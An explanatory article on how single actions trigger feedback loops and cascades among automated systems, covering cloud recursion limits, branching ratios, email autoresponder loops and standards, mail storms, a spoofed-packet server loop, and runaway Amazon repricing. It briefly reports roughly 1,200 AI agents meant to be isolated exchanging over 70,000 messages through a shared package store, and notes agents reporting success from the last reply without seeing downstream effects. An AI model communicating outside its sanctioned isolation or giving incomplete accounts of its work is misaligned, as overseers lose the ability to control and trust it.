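# Feedback loops and cascades between automated systems set off by a single action

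## How one action can set off a chain of automated responses

Automated systems often act on each other's output. A mail server answers incoming messages, a shop's pricing program adjusts to a competitor's prices, and a trading program sells when the market falls. A single action can therefore start a chain of responses that nobody planned. Such chains have occurred in email, online retail, financial markets and cloud computing. More recently, they have occurred among AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan and take actions through tools, for example to send email or run code. Typically, an agent or a simpler program takes one action, receives confirmation that it worked and reports success. Other programs then respond to that action, and further programs respond to them. What determines whether such a chain dies out or grows out of control, and can anyone trace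 it afterwards?

In a hypothetical example, two offices exchange documents through two folders, North and South. A program in the first office copies every new file from North into South, and a program in the second office copies every new file from South into North. Each program adds "copy of" to the file name to avoid overwriting anything. When an employee saves a file called "budget" in North, the first program puts "copy of budget" in South. The second program detects the new file and puts "copy of copy of budget" in North, which triggers the first program again. The copying continues until a disk fills up or someone switches off one of the programs.

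The employee's saved file is the trigger, the single action that starts a chain of automated responses. The copying is a feedback loop, a chain in which a system's output returns to it as input and prompts it to act again. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines the term in much the same way and adds that the cycle can amplify or dampen a system's behaviour. A cascade is a chain that spreads from system to system, whether or not it returns to its start. If a third program emailed a notice about every new file in South, and each notice opened a ticket at a help desk, the folder loop would also cause a cascade. A limit is any rule that ends or slows a chain. Here, either program could end the loop by skipping files whose names begin with "copy of". A circuit breaker is a limit that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold,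 such as a thousand new files in a minute.

A loop much like the folder loop can occur in Lambda, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Lambda runs a customer's code whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a message in a queue. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes code that writes its result to the same queue that started it, and so starts itself again. A common cause is a programmer setting the source and the target to the same value. Lambda attaches to each event a count of how many times it has already started the code, and stops the chain at about 16. This is a form of hop count, a number carried with a message that shows how many systems have handled it. AWS (2026) extended the safeguard to all its commercial regions in August.

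Lambda can detect a loop only if every service in it passes the count on, so it misses loops that include DynamoDB, AWS's database service. Stopping one loop can also start another. A customer may have Lambda send stopped events to a separate queue for inspection. If that queue also starts the code, a second loop begins, and Lambda has to stop that one too.

### Gain and delay

Gain is the factor by which a quantity, such as a price or a message count, changes in one round of a loop. With a gain of g, a quantity that starts at x becomes gⁿ·x after n rounds. If g is below 1, the quantity shrinks. A gain of 0.9 leaves 35% of it after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. If g is exactly 1, the quantity stays the same. If g is above 1, it grows, and a gain of 1.1 multiplies it by 2.6 in ten rounds and by 117 in fifty.

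In the folder loop, each new file in North leads to one new file in North a round later, so the gain is 1 and the folders fill at a steady pace. If the second program instead made two copies of every file, one as a backup, the number of new files would double each round. The twentieth round alone would add more than a million.

The gain of a loop is the product of the gains at each step, so a quantity can keep growing even when every program in the loop follows its own rule correctly. A program that always cuts its input by 10% looks safe on inspection. If it is paired with one that adds 20%, each round multiplies the quantity by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Neither owner can find that number by examining one program. A loop of this kind between two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a biology book on Amazon past $23 million. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov,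 2025) calls such behaviour "emergent" because it arises from the interaction of components and nobody can deduce it from any one of them. In the classification the paper adopts, a system tends to settle when reinforcing and inhibiting feedback work together, and becomes unstable when only one kind operates, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

How fast a loop grows depends on the delay in each round. If one round takes d seconds, t seconds contain t/d rounds, and the quantity grows by a factor of g to the power t/d. Halving the delay squares the growth factor over the same period. If the folder loop with the extra backup takes two seconds per round, it reaches its twentieth round in 40 seconds. At one round a night, it would need twenty days, and the employee would find the first duplicates the next morning. Hammond and colleagues see speed as the distinguishing feature of flash crashes such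 as the one of 6 May 2010, and say that competition pushes firms towards trading programs that act much faster than the people who oversee them. At such speeds, warning people does little to limit a loop. Lambda limits one by stopping it automatically, and AWS's email about the stop can take up to three and a half hours to arrive.

### Branching ratio

The expected size of a branching chain depends on the branching ratio R, the average number of further automated actions that each action causes. One action causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on, so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + … When R is below 1, this sum has a finite value, S. The terms after the first add up to R·S, so S = 1 + R·S, which gives S = 1/(1−R). *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) gives the average length of a chain, including the first action,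 as 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small rise in R therefore adds far more actions when R is close to 1 than when it is well below 1. When R is 1 or more, the terms don't shrink and the expected total has no bound.

Gain and branching ratio can differ within one chain. If two pricing programs each respond to every price change by the other with exactly one of their own, the branching ratio is 1 and the number of actions per round stays level, but the price may double each time.

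A chain can still end when the average is unbounded. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, point out that a random branching process dies out with probability 1 when R is exactly 1, and has some chance of continuing forever only when R is above 1. The folder loop with single copies also has R = 1, but it never ends because every file always produces exactly one copy. They also show that when R is below 1, it equals the share of all events that earlier events triggered. Fitting a branching model to price changes in a heavily traded contract on the S&P 500 share index, they estimated that outside information accounted for about 70% of the changes in 1998 and less than 30% from 2007 on. The model assumes that the rate of outside influence is constant within windows of 10 to 30 minutes, so price changes caused by a sudden burst of news could be counted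 as feedback.

The average is also a poor guide to the typical chain. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) tests the formula on a simulated grid whose residents move when too few of their neighbours are of their own type. The simulation relocated one satisfied resident at random, 2,000 times at each setting, and counted the moves in the resulting cascade. At the lower settings, the mean came within 15% of 1/(1−R). At higher settings, where cascades probably overlapped, the formula gave about twice the true figure. The median cascade was 1 at every setting, so most relocations led to no further move. Someone who tests such a system a few times will probably see nothing happen, because rare long chains account for most of the mean's excess over 1.

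The branching ratio R depends on both the systems and the connections between them. Russo studied code changes submitted by AI agents and counted two changes as connected if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. R is then q·κ, where q is the probability that a fault crosses a given connection and κ is the average number of further connections it meets after crossing. Faults that spread along connections tend to reach heavily connected changes, so κ can be far higher than the average number of connections per change. Among 33,105 changes, a change picked at random had about 2.6 connections, while a change reached through a connection had about 108 further connections. In a random network with those averages, a fault would keep spreading if it crossed more than about one in every 108 connections. Nobody knows how often faults cross. Russo ran a pilot that replayed pairs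 of real changes with a planted fault, but it produced no usable measurement.

Some chains among AI agents stay far below the threshold. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) examined about 223,000 comments from the first week of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post. Posts with any comments drew 5.57 direct replies on average. Those replies drew 0.153 replies each, and the next layer drew 0.008. With a branching ratio (R) of about 0.154 after the first step, the formula predicts 5.57/(1−0.154), or 6.6 comments per post, close to the observed 6.43. When an agent did answer a comment, the median delay was only 4.55 seconds. The conversations were still very short because a shorter delay makes a chain spread sooner but not further, which depends on R. Eziz warns that the platform's ranking of posts or the scheduling of the agents could also explain the pattern, so it may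 not carry over to agents elsewhere.

### Many systems acting at once

In a correlated response, many systems react alike to the same signal without responding to each other. For example, a hundred backup programs that all start at midnight can overload a server. Hammond and colleagues note that trading agents can destabilise a market if they all sell on a common signal, and that the problem could grow if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. A hop count can't prevent a correlated response, because no message passes from one system to the next. Staggering the backup programs' start times would help the server.

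After a failure, a shared cause and true propagation can look the same, but Russo's distinction between them offers a way to tell them apart by repairing the original fault and checking what remains broken. In Russo's hypothetical case, an agent rewrites a function that decides which days belong to a billing period and wrongly drops the last day. Code that fails only because it relies on this function recovers once someone corrects the function. But if a second agent responds to a failing test by changing its own code to agree with the faulty function, the fault has spread, and the second agent's code will still count 30 days in March after the function is corrected.

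A correlated response can also turn into a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how agents independently follow a market or reputation signal, and how each agent's action becomes part of the signal the next one reads. A price is one such signal, because every sale can move it.

### What it means that nobody recorded a chain

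People who investigate a chain afterwards often find that no record of it exists. That can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

Perhaps no system logged the step. CloudTrail, AWS's log of activity in a customer's account, leaves out reads, writes and deletions of individual stored files by default, and AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers pay extra to include them. With the default settings, a folder loop in AWS storage could make a million copies without CloudTrail recording any of them. Other steps go unlogged because nobody knew the connection existed. Russo cites an incident of July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, used a shared store of software packages to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Russo therefore treats a connection missing from the records as unknown rather than absent.

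In other cases the log contains the step but does not link it to its cause. A version history may show that two changes touched one file and that a failure came later, without showing whether the first change caused the failure. According to *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, existing logs are meant for debugging and do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came or whether any are missing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that logs do not clearly separate people's actions from those of the agents acting for them. An identifier passed along the chain, like Lambda's count, can link each step to its cause. It does not always identify a culprit, because harm can come from many individually reasonable actions with no single decisive step. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation".

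In other cases, the record exists, or once existed, but the investigator cannot get it. Reid and colleagues observe that each organisation keeps its own logs and that these are not combined by default. In the folder example, the first office can list the files that arrived in North, but only the second office's log shows which program put them there. Owners also delete old logs to save storage, so if someone notices a chain late, the records of its first steps may already be gone.

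The agent that started the chain can rarely fill these gaps. Reid and colleagues describe an AI agent's work as a repeated cycle of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. The agent usually observes the reply to its own action, such as confirmation that the mail server accepted a message or the storage service saved a file. The cycle ends when the task appears complete, and the agent's report usually ends with the last reply it received. If an AI agent had put the budget in North, it could have truthfully reported success before the first copy appeared in South.

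## Email autoresponders that answer each other

An autoresponder is a program that answers incoming email before anyone has read it, for example with an out-of-office notice or a help desk's acknowledgement. Stories of autoresponders answering each other go back to the early years of email. *Problems with automatic ("answering machine") mail responders* (dm, 1985), a post on the discussion network Usenet, describes a user of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, who set up automatic vacation replies, told some friends about them and left. One friend copied the idea, wrote back to say so and left as well. The first user's program answered this note, and the friend's program answered that reply. Another post, *bouncing messages*, has a version with two professors on sabbatical, in which the whole network slowly ground to a halt. Both stories are second-hand and name nobody, but such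 loops do happen and still cause trouble.

### How two programs start a loop

Suppose Ann emails Ben just before her holiday, when Ben is already away, and each has a program that answers every message. Ben's program sends Ann a notice that he is away. Ann's program treats this notice as new mail and replies with its own, which Ben's program then answers. After Ann's email, each notice causes exactly one more, as in the folder loop with single copies. At two seconds a reply, the programs exchange 43,200 messages a day. Ann and Ben could switch the programs off, but they are unlikely to notice the loop while they are away.

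Limiting each program to one reply per sender per week ends the exchange quickly. Ann's email triggers Ben's notice, which triggers Ann's. Ben's program has already answered Ann, so it doesn't reply again. The exchange ends after three messages, counting the original. If only Ann's program has the limit, the exchange ends after four.

A ticketing system, which opens a numbered case for each customer request, can't adopt this limit so easily, because a customer may report two problems in one week and expect an acknowledgement for each. In *prevent auto response rules for an auto response email*, a user of the business software Salesforce describes a loop with a customer whose system answered all incoming mail. Each acknowledgement drew an automatic answer, which opened another case and produced another acknowledgement. The loop created about 1,000 cases before Salesforce detected it and stopped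 creating more.

Even a program that recognises automatic mail can get into a loop if it replies to reject it. Discourse, a program for running online forums, used to answer automatic messages with a notice that it could not accept them. In *Better support for Auto-Submitted*, a thread on Discourse's support forum, an administrator reports finding 244,276 emails in a forum's inbox. The administrator had entered the same address as the forum's contact address and as the sender of its notifications, so Discourse's rejection notices came back to the inbox it was reading, and it rejected them too. The log of sent mail also showed many rejections going to a Microsoft mail server, and the administrator had not worked out why. The developers wanted to keep the notices because they told people why a message had failed, so they added a marker to each notice and programmed Discourse not to answer any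 message that carried it.

### Mailing lists and "sorcerer's apprentice mode"

A mailing list forwards each message it receives to all its members. If one member's out-of-office program replies to the list's address, the list sends the reply to everyone, including that member, whose program answers again. The loop adds only one new message per round, but a list with 500 members delivers 500 copies of each.

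In *loops with "out of office/vacation" autoresponders*, Williams (2001) reports that a single autoresponder caused a new list to send 5,000 messages to its members before anyone caught it. Williams had trouble with lists that sent replies to all members. Removing the autoresponder's owner from the list did not end the problem, because the mail server then appeared to start a second loop with the address that handled requests to the list. *Out-of-office replies* (Lawrence, 2001) quotes the owner of another list, who stopped a similar loop in less than two hours, after 114 messages. That loop ran at roughly one message a minute, which gave the list's owner time to step in.

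With two such responders on the list, each message draws two notices, and each of those draws two more, so the tenth round alone adds 1,024. By then, a list with 500 members has delivered about a million copies. At two seconds a round, that would take 20 seconds if the servers could keep up. On lists that do not send a message back to its author, a responder does not answer its own notices, so it takes three responders to double the number each round.

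Programmers call this kind of growth "sorcerer's apprentice mode". The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defines it as a bug in which receiving one message causes a program to send several, each of which triggers the same bug. The name comes from Goethe's poem about an apprentice's runaway spell, by way of the film *Fantasia*.

### Marking automatic mail

The main defences come from two RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004) covers autoresponders, and *SMTP* (RFC 5321; Klensin, 2008) covers how servers pass mail to each other. The IETF has since approved a successor to RFC 5321, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, which avoids changes that would break existing mail systems.

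Moore's basic rule is that a responder must never blindly answer every message. Moore defines a field called Auto-Submitted for an email's header, the block of technical lines at the top that mail programs mostly hide from the reader. Automatic answers have the value "auto-replied", and other automatic mail, such as a nightly report, has the value "auto-generated". A message from a person has no such field, or has the value "no". Responders should not answer a message with any other value. If Ann's and Ben's programs both follow these rules, the exchange ends after two messages, because Ben's notice is marked as automatic and Ann's program does not answer it.

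The marker works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it. If Ben's program does both and Ann's does neither, the loop continues, because Ann's notices look like personal mail. The weekly limit, however, ends the loop even if only one program has it. Many programs never add the marker. When a developer asked the makers of Django, a toolkit for building websites, to add it to outgoing mail by default, another contributor noted that no guide to good email practice seemed to mention it. *How to detect automatically generated emails* (2018) describes a detector that its developer ran on about 100,000 messages, and concludes that reliable detection is not always easy.

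A mail server can also drop the Auto-Submitted field, which marks a message as automatic. Atlassian's *Jira Service Management not rejecting or filtering automatic reply emails* describes automatic messages that showed the field when opened in Microsoft Outlook. Microsoft's Exchange server passed them to Atlassian's ticketing system without it, so the system's filter treated them as ordinary mail. Anyone who checked only the ticketing system's copy would wrongly conclude that the sender had never marked the message.

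The marker, if it survives, shows that a program sent the message, but not which program or what started the chain. Moore recommends that automatic replies also include two other fields: In-Reply-To, which gives the identifier of the message they answer, and References, which lists earlier messages in the conversation. Someone with one notice from Ann and Ben's loop could use these fields to trace the chain back to Ann's original email. The length of the References list could also serve as a hop count for the conversation, although Moore doesn't propose that use.

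### The empty return address

An email has two sender addresses. The reader sees the one in the From line. Servers report delivery failures to the other, which is part of the "envelope", the delivery instructions that servers exchange. The receiving server records this second address in the Return-Path field. Leaving it empty signals that nobody should send an automatic reply.

Klensin requires every notice of failed delivery to have an empty return address and forbids servers from sending a failure notice to an empty address. This prevents an endless exchange in which servers report the failure of each other's reports. Moore forbids autoresponders from replying to an empty address and allows them to use one for their own notices. However, Klensin recommends a valid return address on any mail that no standard requires to have an empty one, which includes out-of-office notices. Moore's alternative,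 a dedicated address that never answers mail, satisfies both recommendations.

This defence fails when a responder ignores the return address and replies to the address in the From line or in Reply-To, which a person may have set to an entire mailing list. Moore advises against using either. The defence also fails if a server fills in the empty return address, and *Tools in the war on mail loops* (Bernstein, 1997) reports that some servers did. Even when the defence works, a notice that cannot reach its recipient may disappear without anyone learning of the problem. Bernstein's mail software, qmail, therefore reports such failures to the local administrator. In a delivered message, the only trace of the defence is an empty Return-Path, which suggests that the message was automatic but does not identify anyone.

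### Limits on whom a program answers

Moore recommends sending the same out-of-office notice to each sender at most once in seven days. This limit works without the other system's cooperation, so it also stops loops with programs that don't mark their mail as automatic. It fails against a system that sends every reply from a different address, such as one that contains the ticket number, because each message seems to come from a new sender. The limit adds nothing to the messages, and its only record is the responder's list of people it has answered, which outsiders can't see.

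Several of Moore's other rules deal with mailing lists. An out-of-office program should reply only if its owner's address appears among the message's recipients, which normally excludes mail sent to a list. It may also ignore messages with header fields that mailing lists add. An automatic reply should go to only one address, which keeps a single reply from reaching many other responders.

### Counting servers

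Each server that handles a message adds a line beginning with "Received" to the top of the header, usually with the names of the sending and receiving servers and the time. The number of these lines is a hop count. If a configuration error makes one server pass a message to a second server that passes it straight back, the message keeps moving between them and gains a line at each hop. Klensin requires servers to detect and stop such simple loops. Servers that do so by counting these lines should set a high threshold, normally at least 100.

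A low hop limit stops loops sooner but may reject legitimate mail. Bernstein found in 1997 that some ordinary messages took as many as 20 hops. On a separate page about Received lines, Bernstein gives 25 as the typical limit in sendmail, a widely used mail server. When a message reaches the limit, a server may set it aside or return it to the sender with a failure report, as Microsoft's *Setting the Message Hop Count* describes. The report is a new message, and its empty return address keeps it from starting another loop.

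Bernstein calls hop counting "a weapon of last resort" because it limits how many times a message can be forwarded, but not how many copies are made each time. In his example, a user with three accounts sets each one to forward its mail to the other two, so that every message reaches all three. Each round of forwarding doubles the number of copies. With a limit of 50 hops, the sender of a single email would receive 2⁵⁰ failure notices, or about 1.1 quadrillion, though the servers would fail long before that.

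Bernstein's remedy is the Delivered-To field, which lists each address that has already received the message. An account that finds its own address there refuses to forward the message again. If two of the three accounts make this check, the message bounces only a few times. If only one does, the other two keep exchanging the message until it reaches the hop limit, generating a few hundred notices. The field also helps when two mailing lists are members of each other, which *Delivered-To Header Field* (Crocker, 2022) gives as an example of an infinite loop.

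Hop counts do not stop Ann and Ben's programs, because each notice is a new message with a new header and its count starts at zero. If every notice passes through four servers, the count never exceeds four, even after 43,200 messages in a day. Amazon's Lambda avoids this problem by copying its count from each event to the next. The software company Axway says its mail product automatically catches a message that circulates between servers, but an administrator has to write a rule to catch loops made of new messages.

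Received lines leave the most detailed trace of these defences. An investigator can use them to reconstruct a message's route and timing, unless a server has removed them. Cisco says such removal is a common cause of runaway loops, so the fault that starts a loop can also erase the evidence of it. Many servers also format the lines badly, and Bernstein advises programs to rely only on the time at the end of each line.

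### Two mail storms

The largest documented floods of email began with people replying to everyone on a list, and programs then added more messages. In one at Microsoft in 1997, an employee asked an internal list called Bedlam DL3 why they were on it. Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004), by the engineer Larry Osterman, describes how colleagues replied to the whole list with "Me too!" or with requests to stop replying. Osterman assumes that 1,000 people replied to 13,000 recipients, which gives 13 million copies. If 200 of them also requested automatic confirmation that each recipient had received or opened the message, programs would have sent another 2.6 million. On these figures, about a sixth of the 15.6 million messages were automatic, and all of them passed through the system in about an hour.

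These are estimates from round numbers, and Osterman gives the size of the list as 25,000 in one place and 13,000 in another. They also leave out a feedback loop inside the mail system. The program that passed mail between servers crashed on any message with more than 8,000 recipients, but only after delivering it to the first 8,000. When it restarted, it found the message still in its queue, delivered it to the same 8,000 people and crashed again. Shutting the program down only delayed this, because the waiting messages arrived as soon as it started again. The confirmations could not form a loop, since each went to one person and asked for no answer. Engineers fixed the bug and cleared the queues, and the system recovered in about two days. Microsoft then limited the number of recipients per message.

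A much larger email storm hit England's National Health Service (NHS) on 14 November 2016. Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017) draws on an internal report by NHS Digital, which was responsible for the email system. An IT consultant in Croydon sent a message to a list she believed had fewer than 20 members. A software configuration error sent it to about 840,000 accounts, and people began replying to everyone. The system carried 500 million emails in 75 minutes, compared with three to five million on a normal day. NHS Digital stopped the storm by disabling the "reply all" function and deleting the list.

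Roughly 600 messages to the full list would be enough to produce the total, since 500 million divided by 840,000 is about 595. That agrees with Silicon UK's *‘Test Messages’ Sent To 1.2m Staff Downs NHSmail Email System*, which reported that hundreds of people had replied. Digital Health News gives no figure for automatic replies, but they were probably a small share of the total. If one account in a hundred had an out-of-office notice switched on, each message to the list would have drawn 8,400 notices, adding only 1% to the traffic.

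NHS Digital established the cause because it could examine the whole system. Users could not see the cause because the list looked small to them. The report blamed neither the consultant nor the people who replied. The contract for the email system required a limit on how many emails a user could send at once, but the contractor, Accenture, had never put it in place.

### Internet servers that answer each other's errors

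Loops also occur between some basic internet services, such as those that look up addresses or tell computers the time, which answer each incoming packet of data without checking who sent it. Two faulty servers can keep answering each other's error messages with error messages of their own. An attacker can start the loop by sending one server a single packet that falsely lists the other server as the sender.

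Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, searched nine types of service for pairs of servers that would keep answering each other. They recorded how real servers responded to different messages, graphed which responses would trigger which, and looked for cycles. They found about 296,000 vulnerable servers, which could form billions of looping pairs. *Loop DoS*, an announcement from CISPA, the German research centre where the three work, says that even the attacker can't stop a loop once it has begun. CISPA knew of no real attack of this kind when it published the finding in March 2024, about three months after the researchers had warned the affected manufacturers.

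Internet packets carry a limit on how many times network equipment may forward them, much like the limit on Received lines. It does not stop these loops because each reply is a new packet with a new count, just as each reply between two out-of-office programs is a new message with a new hop count. Tracing the cause is harder than in email because the packet that started the exchange lists the other server as its sender, so the attacker would not appear in either server's log of senders.

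### Whether AI email assistants mark their replies

It is unclear whether widely used AI assistants, such as Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, mark the email they send as automatic. Under Moore's rules, a reply that an AI agent sends without a person's involvement should be marked "auto-replied". Moore forbids the marker on messages that a person produces manually, but the rules date from 2004 and do not cover drafts that a program writes and a person sends.

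Some services let developers decide whether to mark outgoing mail as automatic. Nylas, a company that provides mailboxes for AI agents, lists custom header fields as optional in *How Agent Account mailboxes work*, so developers can add the Auto-Submitted marker but are not required to. For incoming mail, Nylas' *detect auto replies* tells developers to check for Auto-Submitted, because an out-of-office notice otherwise triggers an agent just as a person's reply does. It cites unnamed studies of unsolicited business email in which automatic replies made up 8 to 15% of responses during holiday periods.

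Two AI agents that check incoming mail can still get into a loop if neither marks its own messages as automated. Out-of-office programs send the same text each time, so their loops are easy to recognise, but agents can vary their wording, which can make a loop look like a conversation. Nylas' *Set policies on an AI agent inbox* warns that an agent may loop on a stuck thread or use up its daily sending quota within an hour, and at least one AI agent has kept answering the same emails. Nylas recommends limits enforced by the mail platform, since developers can't rely on the model to stop itself.

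Developers also have a reason to leave out the Auto-Submitted marker. Discourse, for example, refuses mail marked as automatic, so an agent that followed Moore's rules could not post to a Discourse forum by email. *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026) proposes separate fields that identify a message as an agent's and name the people responsible for it. The draft does not mention Auto-Submitted, and a responder that checks only that older field would still answer an agent that used only the new ones.

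## The $23 million biology book on Amazon

In April 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's classic book on how flies develop, which was out of print. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that the site offered 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

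The new copies came from two independent booksellers selling on Amazon as "profnath" and "bordeebook". Profnath had the lower price, and bordeebook asked $2,198,177.95, according to Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011). Both were established businesses, with over 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings in the past year. Eisen first suspected a joke. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were less than $5,000 apart. By the end of that day, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57.

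Eisen kept watching as the prices rose every day. They peaked on 18 April, when bordeebook's copy cost $23,698,655.93. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

### How the two pricing rules combined

Eisen found the pricing rules by dividing one price by the other. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so they doubled about every three rounds.

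These two numbers reproduce the prices Eisen recorded. From bordeebook's first price of $2,198,177.95, profnath's rule gives $2,194,441, and bordeebook's then gives $2,788,233. Profnath's next price is $2,783,493, which leaves the $4,740 gap Eisen saw on the second day. Bordeebook's next price is $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price that evening. Eight more rounds bring the price within $50 of the peak, so both rules probably ran unchanged until then.

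At the same gain, the price would take about 51 rounds to rise from $134.97 to the peak. If the climb began near that price and ran at one round a day, it started around the end of February, and Eisen saw only the last ten rounds. Halving the starting price would add only three days.

The prices would have climbed with any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17%, because the gain is greater than 1 whenever bordeebook's multiplier exceeds 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017. With a gain below 1, the prices would have fallen. If profnath had undercut bordeebook by 25%, for example, the gain would have been 0.75 × 1.270589, or about 0.953, and the prices would have halved in about 14 rounds.

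Prices also fall when both sellers undercut each other. If each program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, the prices would halve in about 204 rounds, or nearly seven months at one round a day. But by 2012, sellers' tools were changing some Amazon prices as often as every 15 minutes, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Amazon sellers playing hardball* (2012), which cites the Financial Times. At one round every 15 minutes, the prices would halve in about two days, and the fly book's 51 rounds would take less than 13 hours.

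Downward price spirals seem to be more common. In *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, a bookseller's response to the case, Gregory (2011) says that competition quickly drives most book prices to the bottom. Many used books end up costing a penny, and their sellers make their profit on the shipping charge.

### How a price ceiling would have ended the climb

Suppose profnath's program had a ceiling of $200 when its price was $106.23. The next two rounds would have raised the price to $134.74 and $170.91. In the third, the rule would have produced $216.78, but the program would have stopped at $200. Bordeebook's program would then have set its price at $254.12, and neither price would have changed again. If only bordeebook's program had the $200 ceiling, its price would have settled at $200 and profnath's at $199.66. A limit in one program is enough to end the loop, as with the weekly reply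 limit for autoresponders.

Victor Rosenman, head of the pricing software company Feedvisor, also called the lack of a price ceiling "a very basic mistake" in the CNN report *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93* (2011). He was surprised that the spiral had happened at all.

A price ceiling limits the damage, but the resulting price can still be unreasonable. Readers discussing Crooked Timber's *Some restrictions apply* (2011) noticed a seller offering a used copy of a book for $999.98 and a new one for $63.50. Another seller was asking $999.99. The readers suggested two explanations, both of which fit the $999.98 and $999.99 prices. One reader thought $999.99 was a default setting, since that seller charged it for all sorts of books. Another thought it more likely that the price had climbed until it hit a ceiling, with the first seller's program staying a penny below the second seller's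 price.

### What Eisen observed and what he inferred

The observed price ratios leave little doubt that at least one program was responding to the other, but the sellers' reasons are Eisen's inference. He presumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. It was harder to explain why bordeebook always set a higher price. Eisen considered that some buyers might pay extra for a seller with many good ratings, but he preferred the explanation that bordeebook had no copy. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and resell it, and the 27% markup would cover the cost.

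People in the book trade recognise both strategies. Gregory describes sellers who overprice everything, hoping buyers will think their copy is special. *Bookjacking* (Langer, 2021) describes sellers who work from databases of books instead of stock, set prices automatically and order a copy from another seller only after a customer has bought it. These accounts make Eisen's guess plausible, but they don't show which strategy bordeebook used.

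The prices also suggest that each program compared its price only with other new copies, and there was only one. If either program had included used copies, the cheapest of which was $35.54, and based its price on the lowest, it could not have followed the other seller's price into the millions.

### Who had a record of the spiral

The public account comes mainly from the notes of Eisen, an outsider who needed the book. He could work out the pricing rules because Amazon shows sellers' prices to everyone, whereas only people with access to the mailboxes or servers can see a loop between two autoresponders. Amazon and the two sellers probably had fuller records, including the time of each price change and each program's settings, but none of them appears to have explained the case publicly.

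The trigger is therefore unknown. It wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the prices would have climbed from any starting point once both rules were active. One seller may have added the book to its stock list or switched on a pricing program.

It is also unclear who intervened. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed, since profnath's price fell in one step to an ordinary $106.23. Bordeebook did not need to decide anything for its own price to drop to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The reset did not fix the rules, and by 23 April the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*). The old rules would not have produced that figure from the reset prices, so someone had probably changed a rule or another seller had become involved. The following Tuesday, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reported that profnath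 no longer offered the book, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, and a third seller had one in better condition for $197.67.

Eisen thought it impossible that he had found the only spiral of this kind. Others have suspected more, for example in the discussion of a $33,634.25 book on Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022). But a single high price is weak evidence, because it could also come from a typing error or a default setting. Eisen could identify the loop because he had a series of prices from both sellers.

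### The RepricerExpress fault of 2014

Absurd prices can also come from an error in a single program. On the evening of 12 December 2014, many items on Amazon's UK site dropped to a penny. Their sellers all used RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts prices based on competitors' prices. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that a video games shop, Go2Games, had shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59.

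Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributed the prices to a "self-reinforcing loop", but RepricerExpress, the company behind the tool, did not describe one. Its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* only that a problem with the tool had sent incorrect prices to Amazon. The tool was supposed never to price items below a seller's minimum, but Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* notes that it somehow ignored this safeguard.

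A faulty program that sent the wrong price directly is a better explanation for the penny prices than the tool's customers undercutting each other, unless they did so in much larger steps than profnath. Undercutting could in principle have brought prices down to a penny once the minimums stopped working, but the speed makes that unlikely. At profnath's rate, a £50 item would need about 5,000 price changes to reach a penny, or more than one a second for an hour. The company was still looking for the cause two days later.

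The company said it had corrected new prices within about an hour of the first reports. Over the next few hours, the company replaced the wrong prices already on Amazon with the original prices that sellers had loaded into the tool. This restored the prices but could not recover goods already on their way to customers. Amazon cancelled most of the orders. Sellers who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses were most at risk, because Amazon could ship an item before its owner noticed the price.

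### How often pricing programs react to each other

There seems to be no recent public count of how many price changes on Amazon are reactions to another program's change, only figures on how common the programs are. In *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) found 185 tools from 130 firms that can change prices without human approval, some of which cost a few dozen euros a month. They cite a 2015 estimate that such tools set roughly 30% of prices among sellers on Amazon's US marketplace, and expect the share to have grown considerably. Their survey relies on the firms' descriptions of their products because the software is secret.

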